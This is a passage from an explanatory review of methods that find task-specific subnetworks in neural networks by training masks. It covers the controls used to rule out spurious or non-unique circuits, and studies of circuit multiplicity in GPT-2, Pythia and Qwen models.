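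The last column shows how strongly s responds to the loss and the penalty, because the slope of σ(βs) with respect to s is β · m(1 − m). For a weight whose s is still −0.1, the response rises until about epoch 30. By epoch 50 it has fallen to roughly 1/500 of its peak, so the decision to keep or remove the weight is practically final. With a larger final β, this happens earlier. Savarese and colleagues recommend a final β of about 150 or 200.

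Until late in training, the soft mask also rescales the weights. The four-weight network that computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ returns 22 for the inputs 5 and 4. With every s at −0.1, the mask multiplies each weight by 0.475. Each input passes through two weights, so the output is multiplied by 0.475² and falls to about 5. In deeper networks, this effect can compound over many layers. Csordás and colleagues wanted to rule out this rescaling, and continuous sparsification removes it only as β becomes large. Zhang and colleagues report that masks on pretrained image networks often showed no improvement for much of early training, which they attribute to the schedule for β. An experimenter who stopped then could wrongly conclude that the network contained no suitable subnetwork.

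Zhang and colleagues write their penalty as λ · ‖σ(βs)‖₀, where the subscript 0 denotes the L0 norm, the number of non-zero entries. But a sigmoid is never exactly zero, so this expression would count every weight whatever the mask, and gradient descent could not reduce it. Savarese and colleagues instead write λ · ‖σ(βs)‖₁, which uses the sum of the soft mask entries. For four weights with s = −0.1, the L0 norm is 4 at every epoch, while the sum falls from 1.9 to about 0.0002. The two are equal once every mask entry is 0 or 1, which probably explains the notation. Since Zhang and colleagues present their method as that of Savarese and colleagues, they presumably used the sum.

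NeuroSurgeon implements both hard concrete masks and continuous sparsification. It works with models from the Hugging Face Transformers library, including GPT-2, BERT and the image networks ResNet and ViT. Zhang and colleagues built their code on NeuroSurgeon.

### How strongly to penalize size

If λ is too small, the mask keeps weights that do nothing for the task. If it is too large, the mask drops weights the task needs, because keeping them would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the task loss. No single value suits every network, so experimenters usually train masks with several values and compare them. Zhang and colleagues tried 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their arithmetic experiments. The values are this small because the penalty adds up over a very large number of weights. Their subnetworks kept between 7.7% of the maskable weights in a two-layer transformer and 3.2% in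 a twelve-layer one, and all of them solved the target task perfectly or almost perfectly.

A sensible sweep starts with values of λ a factor of ten apart and adds finer steps where accuracy begins to fall. The experimenter sets each mask's values to 0 or 1, measures its accuracy on held-out examples, and picks the sparsest mask whose accuracy is within a margin chosen beforehand. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier circuit searches evaluated masks on the same examples used to find them. They split their own data into training, validation and test sets to avoid rewarding overfitting.

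In continuous sparsification, the starting value of s can matter more than λ. When Savarese and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 10⁻⁸ in a small image network, sparsity hardly changed. Varying the starting value between −0.3 and +0.3 had a strong effect, and the share of weights kept rose steadily with it. Even when λ is zero, a weight that starts with a negative s is removed unless the loss gradient pushes s above zero. They suggest a binary search over starting values to reach a chosen sparsity. But they trained the weights along with the mask, so λ may matter more when the weights are frozen.

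It is also possible to set the size directly and let the penalty adjust itself. Edge Pruning adds

λ₁(t − sparsity) + λ₂(t − sparsity)²,

where t is a target that rises steadily during training. Gradient descent on the mask tries to reduce this term, while gradient ascent on λ₁ and λ₂ tries to increase it, so the pressure builds for as long as the mask misses its target. In practice runs settle slightly below t, and Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting the final t above 1, a sparsity no mask can reach, to push the mask further.

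Arora and Teuscher found this kind of adjustment unstable in their experiments, even after extensive tuning. Their alternative, GradBalance, measures the gradients of the task objective and the size constraint at each step. While the mask is too large, it moves λ towards the length of the task gradient divided by the length of the size gradient, so that both influence the mask equally. For example, if the task gradient has length 2 and the size gradient 0.5, λ moves towards 4. Once the mask is small enough, λ moves towards zero. Nothing then pushes the size back up, and Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that the mask can therefore become too sparse when the target keeps many weights.

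### Fixing the final mask

After training, the experimenter must convert the learned numbers to zeros and ones. In continuous sparsification, the usual rule is to keep every weight with s above zero, which gives the mask that would result if β grew without limit. Csordás and colleagues keep a weight if σ(l) is above 0.5. For hard concrete masks, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and compute min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1)). This suits compression, but it can leave intermediate values. At log α = 1, the mask entry is 0.78, so the network would run with a rescaled weight. Studies of subnetworks therefore add a cut-off, which is 0.5 in Edge Pruning.

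A cut-off is harmless if nearly all the entries already lie close to 0 or 1, as Csordás and colleagues generally found. Otherwise it can undo the training, as when it deleted a whole layer in their early trials with large embeddings. Experimenters can detect this problem by checking how the entries are distributed and measuring accuracy again after the cut. Arora and Teuscher instead keep a fixed number of weights, choosing those with the highest keep-probabilities. This guarantees the size of the mask, but it may keep one weight and drop another whose probability is almost identical.

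### How the methods compare

Savarese and colleagues compared pruning methods by how many weights each could remove from ResNet-20, a small image classifier, while staying within 2% of its original accuracy. Continuous sparsification removed 94.4%, magnitude pruning 80.0% and hard concrete masks 13.6%. They attribute the hard concrete result to random sampling, because the network trains with a new mask at every step but then has to work with a single fixed one. They also cite *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which hard concrete training couldn't sparsify a residual network without reducing its accuracy to chance.

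More recent work makes randomness look less decisive. Concrete Ticket Search, the method of Arora and Teuscher, also draws random masks, using the concrete distribution without the stretch to exact zeros and ones. But it freezes the weights during the search, and its best version rewards agreement with the full network's outputs. They applied it to a ResNet-20 early in training, kept 1.44% of the weights, and then trained the network that remained:

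| Method | Epochs in total | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.6% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, short search | 180 | 79.0% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, full search | 320 | 80.3% |
| Repeated training and magnitude pruning | 3,058 | 80.9% |

At 99.3% sparsity, Concrete Ticket Search reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while repeated pruning reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. Repeated pruning was more accurate at lower sparsities. On the larger ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights left, repeated pruning reached 71.3% in 35 hours, and Concrete Ticket Search reached 66.3% in 21 hours.

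These results are strong evidence that a joint search over all the weights works better than a one-off gradient score, but weaker evidence about which method to use on a network that is already trained. Savarese and colleagues trained the weights together with the mask, and Arora and Teuscher trained them after choosing it, so both experiments favor masks whose weights train well. Interpretability researchers instead want masks that show what frozen weights already do.

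The experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues are closer to that purpose because they leave GPT-2's weights unchanged. On indirect object identification with varied sentence templates, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method to match the full model equally closely. On simpler tasks and at low sparsity, it was only competitive with ACDC and EAP. EAP is also faster on small datasets, so it is a reasonable method to try first. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning found circuits that matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its connections, but this took 32 H100 GPUs.

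Mask training otherwise adds little computation. Each maskable part needs one extra trainable number, which Savarese and colleagues report makes an epoch about 10% slower. Sweeping over starting values adds more. Their eleven values took 4,675 epochs when run one after another, compared with 2,550 for a single run of repeated magnitude pruning through thirty sparsity levels. With enough machines to run all eleven at once, continuous sparsification took only as long as 425 epochs.

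### Training an agent to find circuits

All these methods start from scratch for every target task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, instead trained one agent to prune GPT-2 small for many tasks, so that the agent could reuse what it had learned. The agent is a separate network trained by reinforcement learning, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, too many for the agent to choose among. Khadka first ranked them with EAP-IG, a more careful version of EAP, and kept the top 3,000. At each step the agent removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, removes all the remaining connections out of one component, or stops. The removed connections carry values from an altered input, and a run of the model measures how faithful the remaining circuit is:

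f = 1 − KL / KL_cut.

KL is the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, and KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. A perfect match therefore scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The reward is the increase in

w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f),

where k of the K candidate connections remain and τ is now the target for faithfulness. Removing a connection earns a small reward as long as f stays above τ. Below that level, a much larger penalty applies.

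Khadka trained the agent on four variants each of three behaviours: indirect object identification, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. Khadka then tested it on seven new behaviours without further training. On a simple syllogism, it returned a circuit of 1,175 connections with a faithfulness of 0.83. After 80 iterations of extra training on that task, it returned a circuit of 290 connections with a faithfulness of 0.92. Agents trained from scratch for 200 iterations still produced larger circuits than the pretrained agent on six of the seven behaviours. This is good evidence that the pretrained agent had learned something general about pruning.

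The method also did more than reproduce its initial ranking. If Khadka had kept the same number of top-scoring connections instead, between 30% and 50% of the connections in the method's circuits would have been left out. Deleting these connections reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours, which supports the criticism that gradient scores undervalue some parts.

For a single task, though, the older methods are usually better. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours, including one of 108 connections for the simple syllogism. EAP-IG needed only 100 connections for choosing a later year, where the agent kept 464. It did badly when a behaviour was spread across the model, and on the syllogism even all 3,000 candidates fell just short of the 0.9 target. Khadka didn't compare the agent with Edge Pruning or any other method that trains a mask by gradient descent, though these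 are the methods most like it.

Reusing the agent hasn't yet saved computation either. The agent needs about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 to find a circuit, while ACDC averaged about 8,300 over the ten behaviours. But training the agent took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to handle roughly a hundred new tasks before it used fewer runs in total than ACDC. With the extra training that produced its best circuits, it would never use fewer, because that training adds about 40,000 runs per task. The initial ranking also limits which behaviours the agent can handle. Khadka left out induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit required around 16,000 candidate connections.

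## Testing a subnetwork against controls

The search that finds a subnetwork may also give it the ability to perform the target task. Mask training is a form of training because choosing which weights to keep changes what the network computes, even though the kept weights don't change. Before concluding that the full network contains a mechanism, an experimenter has to rule out that mask training created it.

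### Masks over untrained weights

Training a mask can itself teach a network a task, which is easiest to see in networks whose weights were never trained. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze small image networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. One network, with 266,000 weights, classified handwritten digits into ten classes. Its accuracy before training was about 10%, no better than guessing, and a random mask didn't help. A trained mask raised it to 95.3%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training of the weights. On CIFAR-10, a network with 2.4 million weights reached 65.4% with a trained mask and 75.4% with trained weights. Multiplying the remaining weights in each layer by a common factor, to compensate for the removed ones, raised the masked networks' accuracy to 97.8% on the digits and 71.7% on CIFAR-10.

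Setting a weight to zero changes it, and if training would have shrunk the weight, the mask moves it in the same direction in a single step. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of the digit network and noted which weights ended up large. They then returned to the random starting weights and applied only a mask from the trained copy, which kept the weights in those positions and zeroed the rest. The untrained network's accuracy was nearly 40%. It was about 80% when the mask kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training.

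Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues obtained similar results at a much larger scale in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). Their method, edge-popup, gives each weight an adjustable score and keeps the highest-scoring share of each layer. They applied it to Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The weights were random in sign but equal in size within each layer. A subnetwork of 20.6 million of these weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights.

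On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues' masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. The researchers point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest at 50%. Widening the network also helped, even with the number of kept weights fixed. Both results suggest that success depends on how many subnetworks there are to choose from, so the danger should grow with the size of the model.

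*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a wide enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates a given target network. The target has l layers and weights below a certain size, and the random network has 2l layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The subnetwork's output stays within a chosen error ε of the target's for every input of length at most 1. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with 1/ε.

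The proof builds each target weight from two hidden units. For example, to reproduce a weight of 0.6, the mask can keep one unit with an incoming weight of 0.75 and an outgoing weight of 0.8, and another with weights of −0.75 and −0.8. Hidden units replace negative sums with zero, so the first unit contributes 0.6x when x is positive and the second contributes 0.6x when x is negative, which gives 0.6x for every input. Random weights rarely match these values exactly, but each unit has some chance of being close enough. With enough units, both kinds are almost certain to be present, and the mask removes the rest.

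The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the mask, and Malach and colleagues show that finding the best one is computationally hard in general. They also show that masking whole units is weaker than masking single weights. In a network with one hidden layer, choosing units achieves no more than leaving the hidden weights random and training the output layer. Unit masks can therefore create fewer behaviours by accident than weight masks can.

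Masking can also make untrained language models perform a task. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found masks that made a single layer of random weights translate text. On two standard benchmarks, the masked networks scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained embeddings, they scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) later extended the existence proof for such subnetworks to attention and to transformers.

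Trainable parts outside the mask can add to the problem. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) froze the random weights of a network with 32,000 hidden units and trained only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. With a separate set of 32,000 biases for each of seven image tasks, the network nearly matched a fully trained one with about 25 million trainable parameters on most of the tasks. A sufficiently negative bias switches a unit off, so training biases can have the same effect as training a mask over units. An experimenter should freeze the biases during mask training or count them as part of the search.

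### What each control can rule out

Suppose a network solves the picture puzzles about shapes that lie inside or touch one another, and a search has produced a mask for "inside". Guessing one of the four images gives 25% accuracy. Six tests help show whether the network uses the subnetwork to solve the puzzles.

The experimenter first runs the final mask, with every entry at 0 or 1, on new examples of the target task. Low accuracy means that the network has no such subnetwork, that the search failed to find it, or that the values substituted for the removed parts damaged it. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) took a circuit that ACDC had found for indirect object identification and set every other connection to zero. The circuit scored 51.6%, where guessing between the two names gives 50%. ACDC had found it by substituting values from altered inputs. Yu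 and colleagues consider that method too lenient because those values closely resemble the originals (cosine similarity 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). The resemblance isn't conclusive, since the information about a name may occupy only a small part of a signal. High accuracy shows that the subnetwork is sufficient for the task. Accuracy far above the full network's, as Wei and colleagues found for vowels, suggests that the mask has added something.

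The subnetwork should also fail at other tasks. If the "inside" subnetwork also passes the "touching" test, either the network handles both with the same weights or the size penalty was too weak to separate them. Failure at other tasks is only weak evidence of a real mechanism. Mask training doesn't reward other abilities, so a subnetwork whose behaviour was created by that training would normally fail at them too.

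The complement, which is the network without the subnetwork, should fail at "inside" but still manage "touching", since failure at both could be general damage. If it succeeds at "inside", the full network has another way to do the task, and the subnetwork may be a redundant copy or an artifact of the search. The subnetwork and the complement can also both fail at the target task. The ACDC circuit that Yu and colleagues tested held 2.45% of GPT-2's connections, and without them the model scored 50.6%. The circuit therefore contained something necessary, but it wasn't sufficient when the other connections were zeroed.

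A complement that does worse than guessing still has some information about the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed three connections from GPT-2, and its accuracy on indirect object identification fell from 100% to 31.2%. The model then chose the wrong one of two names more than two-thirds of the time, so it must still have been distinguishing between them, although the paper describes a score of this size as close to chance.

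The fourth test replaces the learned mask with a random one that keeps the same number of weights in each layer. If the random mask does as well, the task doesn't depend on which weights remain. Matching only the total would be unfair, because the learned mask could do better just by keeping more of a layer that the network needs. In research on lottery tickets, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested SNIP, GraSP and two other methods that prune a network before training it. They shuffled each mask within its layers, or drew new starting weights, before training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, so the methods had found nothing useful beyond how many weights to keep in each layer.

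In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) found that reinitializing and shuffling barely affected the distribution of the remaining weights. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) kept a preset proportion of the weights in each layer, chosen at random. These "random tickets" matched or beat the masks that other methods had chosen from the starting weights. Shuffling does harm masks based on the size of trained weights, as Frankle and colleagues also found. Arora and Teuscher report that masks from Concrete Ticket Search pass the same checks.

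In a trained network, the experimenter can run a random subnetwork alone, and can also remove it to see whether this does as much damage as removing the learned one. Neither comparison shows whether mask training built the behaviour itself. The masks of Zhou and colleagues beat random masks by 85 percentage points at recognising digits, even though the network's weights had never been trained.

To measure how much accuracy the mask search can produce by itself, the experimenter repeats it on an untrained network of the same design, using the same data, penalty, number of steps and trainable parts. If the resulting subnetwork is almost as accurate as the original one, the original result is only weak evidence about what the trained network had learned. Studies of modularity and shape bias have used this control.

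Finally, the experimenter repeats the work with new random seeds. If accuracy varies widely between searches on one network, the search is unreliable. A result that holds on one trained network but not on others of the same design is specific to that network. Searches can also reach the same accuracy while choosing different parts. Two searches by Chen and colleagues both reached 100% on indirect object identification, but only 18.5% of the connections kept by at least one mask were kept by both. Random masks of similar size would share about 1.5%, so the overlap was well above chance, but the two searches still found different subnetworks.

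The invented accuracies below show how a sound finding and a spurious one might compare.

| Test | Sound finding | Spurious finding |
|---|---|---|
| Full network on "inside" | 96% | 96% |
| Subnetwork on "inside" | 95% | 94% |
| Subnetwork on "touching" | 27% | 26% |
| Complement on "inside" | 29% | 94% |
| Complement on "touching" | 92% | 93% |
| Random mask with the same layer counts, on "inside" | 25% | 25% |
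| Same mask training on an untrained network, on "inside" | 38% | 91% |
| Five new searches, on "inside" | 94–96% | 92–95% |

Only the rows for the complement's accuracy on "inside" and the result on the untrained network distinguish the findings. If the complement had succeeded but the untrained network had stayed at 38%, redundancy would be the more likely explanation. If the complement had failed but the untrained network had reached 91%, the trained network would need something in the mask, but choosing the mask could still have created the subnetwork's behaviour around that part.

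### Subnetwork probing

Cao and colleagues used untrained networks to compare two ways of probing a language model: masks and small added networks. They tested both methods in BERT on three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding the grammatical links between words, and recognising names of people, places and organisations. Each mask entry controlled the 768 weights of one neuron, so a mask consisted of 55,296 yes-or-no choices. The added network had about 1.2 million adjustable numbers. Both methods also trained a final classifier.

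One test applied each method to the pretrained model, a version with trained word embeddings but random weights elsewhere, and a version with all weights random. A good probe should score high on the pretrained model and low on the others.

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Random except embeddings | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Added network | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
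| Grammatical links | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical links | Added network | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | Added network | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

On the pretrained model, the masks scored higher than the added network in all three tasks. On the random models, where lower scores are better, their advantage is less consistent. It is large only for names in the fully random model, and for parts of speech the masks scored slightly higher than the added network on both random versions. The 87.5 for parts of speech isn't a problem in itself, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech and the trained embeddings identify the word. For grammatical links, which depend more on context, the pretrained model scored more than 30 points above either random version, which is good evidence that the mask used something BERT had learned.

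Cao and colleagues also varied how many choices each method had. When a single mask entry controlled an entire weight matrix, the masks had only 72 choices but still did well on parts of speech and grammatical links. The added network's accuracy fell sharply when they restricted it to about 20,000 bits. This complements the random-model test because 72 choices leave little room to build a parser, although the final classifier can still learn part of the task.

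The position of the kept weights also differed between the two models. In the pretrained model, the subnetworks for parts of speech lay in lower layers than those for grammatical links, which lay below those for names. In the version with random weights above the embeddings, the subnetworks were spread evenly over the layers. If a mask built its behaviour from arbitrary weights, there would be no reason to expect those weights to concentrate at a particular depth.

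Wei and colleagues ran a similar control on speech networks, using random classifiers as well as random encoders. With masks, the pretrained HuBERT identified 89.2% of vowels and a random HuBERT identified 77.3%. Guessing among the 15 vowels would give about 7%. The figures for Wav2Vec 2.0 were 85.6% and 74.3%, and even its masked random version did 19 percentage points better than the full pretrained network. The masked pretrained and random versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 scored 88.7% and 89% at detecting faked speech, but about nine-tenths of that dataset is fake, so a network that always answered "fake" would have done as well.

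Wei and colleagues argue that if masks were building networks out of noise, the random models should have matched the pretrained ones. The gaps show that pretraining helped, but not that the masks found mechanisms the pretrained networks already used, because it may be easier to build a new mechanism from trained weights than from random ones. In 2018, Mallya and colleagues gave a trained image network new tasks by learning masks over its weights, a precedent that Cao and colleagues mention. A further control would be to train a mask on the pretrained network for a task it can't already do, such as reproducing arbitrary labels. If that mask succeeds, a mask's success on the real task is weak evidence of an existing mechanism. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks of this kind for added classifiers in 2019.

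### Training the complement to fail

The loss term that rewards a failing complement comes from DiscoGP, which Yu and colleagues introduced and Wei and colleagues applied to speech in September 2026. At each training step, DiscoGP runs the network once with the mask m and once with the reversed mask 1 − m. The loss is

L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse.

The faithfulness term rewards the subnetwork for giving the full network's answers, and the last term is the usual size penalty. For an example with K possible answers, the completeness term is

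−(1/K) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K),

where p₁ to p_K are the complement's probabilities for the answers. The term is smallest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. With two answers, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.20 for 0.9 and 0.1, whichever answer gets the 0.9. The loss therefore penalizes a confidently wrong complement as much as a confidently right one.

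If the complement fails after this training, the failure is still evidence that the subnetwork is necessary in a limited sense. The weights haven't changed, so removing the subnetwork does stop the network from performing the task, and the experimenter can confirm this on examples that weren't used to train the mask. But the failure doesn't show that the network needs the mechanism that the subnetwork implements.

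The redundant version of the four-weight network shows why. One half returns 2x₁, the other returns 3x₁, and only the sign of x₁ matters. With the mask (1, 0, 1, 0), the complement also succeeds, which correctly shows that the first half isn't necessary. The completeness term instead favours (1, 1, 1, 0). The extra weight, w₂, does nothing in the subnetwork because its signal never reaches the output, but removing it from the complement leaves only w₄, which returns 0 for every input. The complement then fails, even though the network could still do the task without the subnetwork's computation.

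The same thing can happen with a behaviour that mask training has built. If the mask also takes a few essential weights from the network's real mechanism, the complement fails and the finding looks sound. In the invented table, the spurious finding's complement would drop from 94% to about 25%, which would remove one of the two results that showed it was spurious. The random-model control can't fully replace that result, because it can't show what a mask could build from trained weights.

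Chen and colleagues provide evidence that this concern applies to real models. They used the DiscoGP objective, with an added penalty on overlap, to find two masks for indirect object identification in GPT-2. One kept 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common. Each subnetwork scored 100% alone. The complement of the smaller mask contained all of the larger one's connections except those 96, but it scored only 46.2%. This low score doesn't show that the task needs most of the connections in the smaller mask, since the larger subnetwork works with only 96 of them.

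A small bottleneck may explain this. The three connections that Chen and colleagues removed form a path from the input, through the first MLP and one attention head, to the output. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Any mask that includes two of these connections could therefore have a complement that fails, regardless of what the mask's other thousand connections do.

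Wei and colleagues' main results give the accuracy and size of each subnetwork but not the accuracy of its complement, so they don't show how well the completeness term worked. Even if the complement's accuracy were at chance, it would need further checks. Yu and colleagues describe a clean-up step that removes kept parts with no route from the input or to the output. In the four-weight example, forming the complement again after this step would return w₂ to it, and the complement would succeed. But the clean-up wouldn't remove a part that helps the subnetwork a little and whose absence disables the complement. A stronger check is to train another mask with λ_c set to zero and test its complement, since that search wouldn't reward masks whose complements fail.

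## Whether the subnetwork found is the only one

Even if a subnetwork passes the controls for spurious masks, others in the same network might pass them too. For example, a network might have an input x that is 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units, A and B, each copy x. A third unit, C, adds twice A's output to twice B's, and the network outputs "yes" if the total is above 1.

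| Units kept | Total when x = 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | yes |
| A and C | 2 | yes |
| B and C | 2 | yes |
| B alone | 0 | no |
| A alone | 0 | no |

The subnetwork of A and C passes both tests because it is sufficient and its complement, B alone, fails. The subnetwork of B and C also passes both. A search with a size penalty will return one of the two without showing that the other exists. The number of subnetworks that pass also depends on the standard. If "yes" required a total above 3, the network would need all three units, and there would be only one answer to find.

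### Checking every candidate

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria for validity. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

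The researchers looked for incompatible explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it with all other units and connections removed, and 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour with zero error.

They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, a perfect circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its units' activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique explanation either. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms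 and found 159 places in the network where changing the internal signals had exactly the effect that an algorithm predicted, including matches for both algorithms.

Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by connections that do nothing, and preferring smaller circuits would rule out the ones with these extra connections. But Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity never left just one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

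As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so spare capacity seems to be part of the cause. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each is valid for the whole network if all the earlier layers are kept. However, the part whose circuits they could enumerate was about as small as the XOR network.

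### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but repeated searches find different ones. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches of GPT-2 for a subnetwork that performs indirect object identification, each from a different random start. The subnetworks averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them. A stricter loss apparently leaves fewer possible circuits. When the loss required circuits to match the full model's output probabilities, any two that Edge Pruning found shared at least 34% of the connections that appeared in either. The minimum was 6.4% when the loss required only correct answers on the task.

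*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether such differences in structure matter. The researchers tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the models' training data, or from a mixture of all four, but the rule for solving the task stayed the same. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

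Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. To test whether this difference meant that the models copy rare and common words in different ways, the researchers started from the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the added connections came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared connections and a complete circuit.

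A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, with the first token showing which to use. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The same tests then showed that connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

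Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analyst's choices instead of the inputs. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale argues that a circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have filed a different one. The study crossed seven choices, with every option taken from published software:

- the search objective
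- the ablation method
- the kind of altered input
- the score for evaluating a circuit
- the threshold that sets its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Of the 15,840 combinations that ran for indirect object identification in GPT-2, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement describing which layers it was in and how widely it spread. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

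Much of this disagreement came from differences in size, since the circuits had anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only on their choice of layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions. The evaluation score was the most influential of the seven choices, but fixing it lowered the original disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

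### Small groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin (the model's score for the right city minus its score for the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it.

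Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so zeroing them had removed a near-constant signal that the model depends on. There was no sign that this signal carried any information about the country. For eight of the ten questions, subsets with no neuron in common could each produce half the full effect. None of these subsets helps explain how the model picks the right capital.

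A second experiment used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they took when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. The smallest subset of neurons that had this effect contained between one and eight, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had it.

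These alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after some of the results had been seen. Arithmetic alone could produce the pattern, even if the network's mechanism were the same in every case. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, then with a margin of 3, any four neurons change the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that work. With a margin of 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four.

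### Whether the findings conflict

Mahale presents the differences between circuits as a response to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. If a search picks one of several equivalent circuits, the circuits it returns should behave alike, but Mahale's did not. However, the two studies used different criteria for what counts as a circuit and compared circuits in different ways.

| Study | What varied | What a subset had to do | How the study compared behaviour |
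|---|---|---|---|
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Word frequency | Keep the output close to the full model's | Accuracy on the other bands' inputs |
| Mahale | Seven analytic choices | Pass a threshold on one of four scores | Agreement on individual examples |
| Yavuz | Which of 12 neurons to replace | Change the model's answer | Whether separate subsets cause the same change |

Pairs of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, a third of the circuits had just ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 95% depending on size. A circuit with near-chance accuracy doesn't offer another explanation of how GPT-2 does the task, and there is no reason to expect it to agree with other circuits. By contrast, in *Many Circuits,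 One Mechanism*, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, on a task where guessing almost never works.

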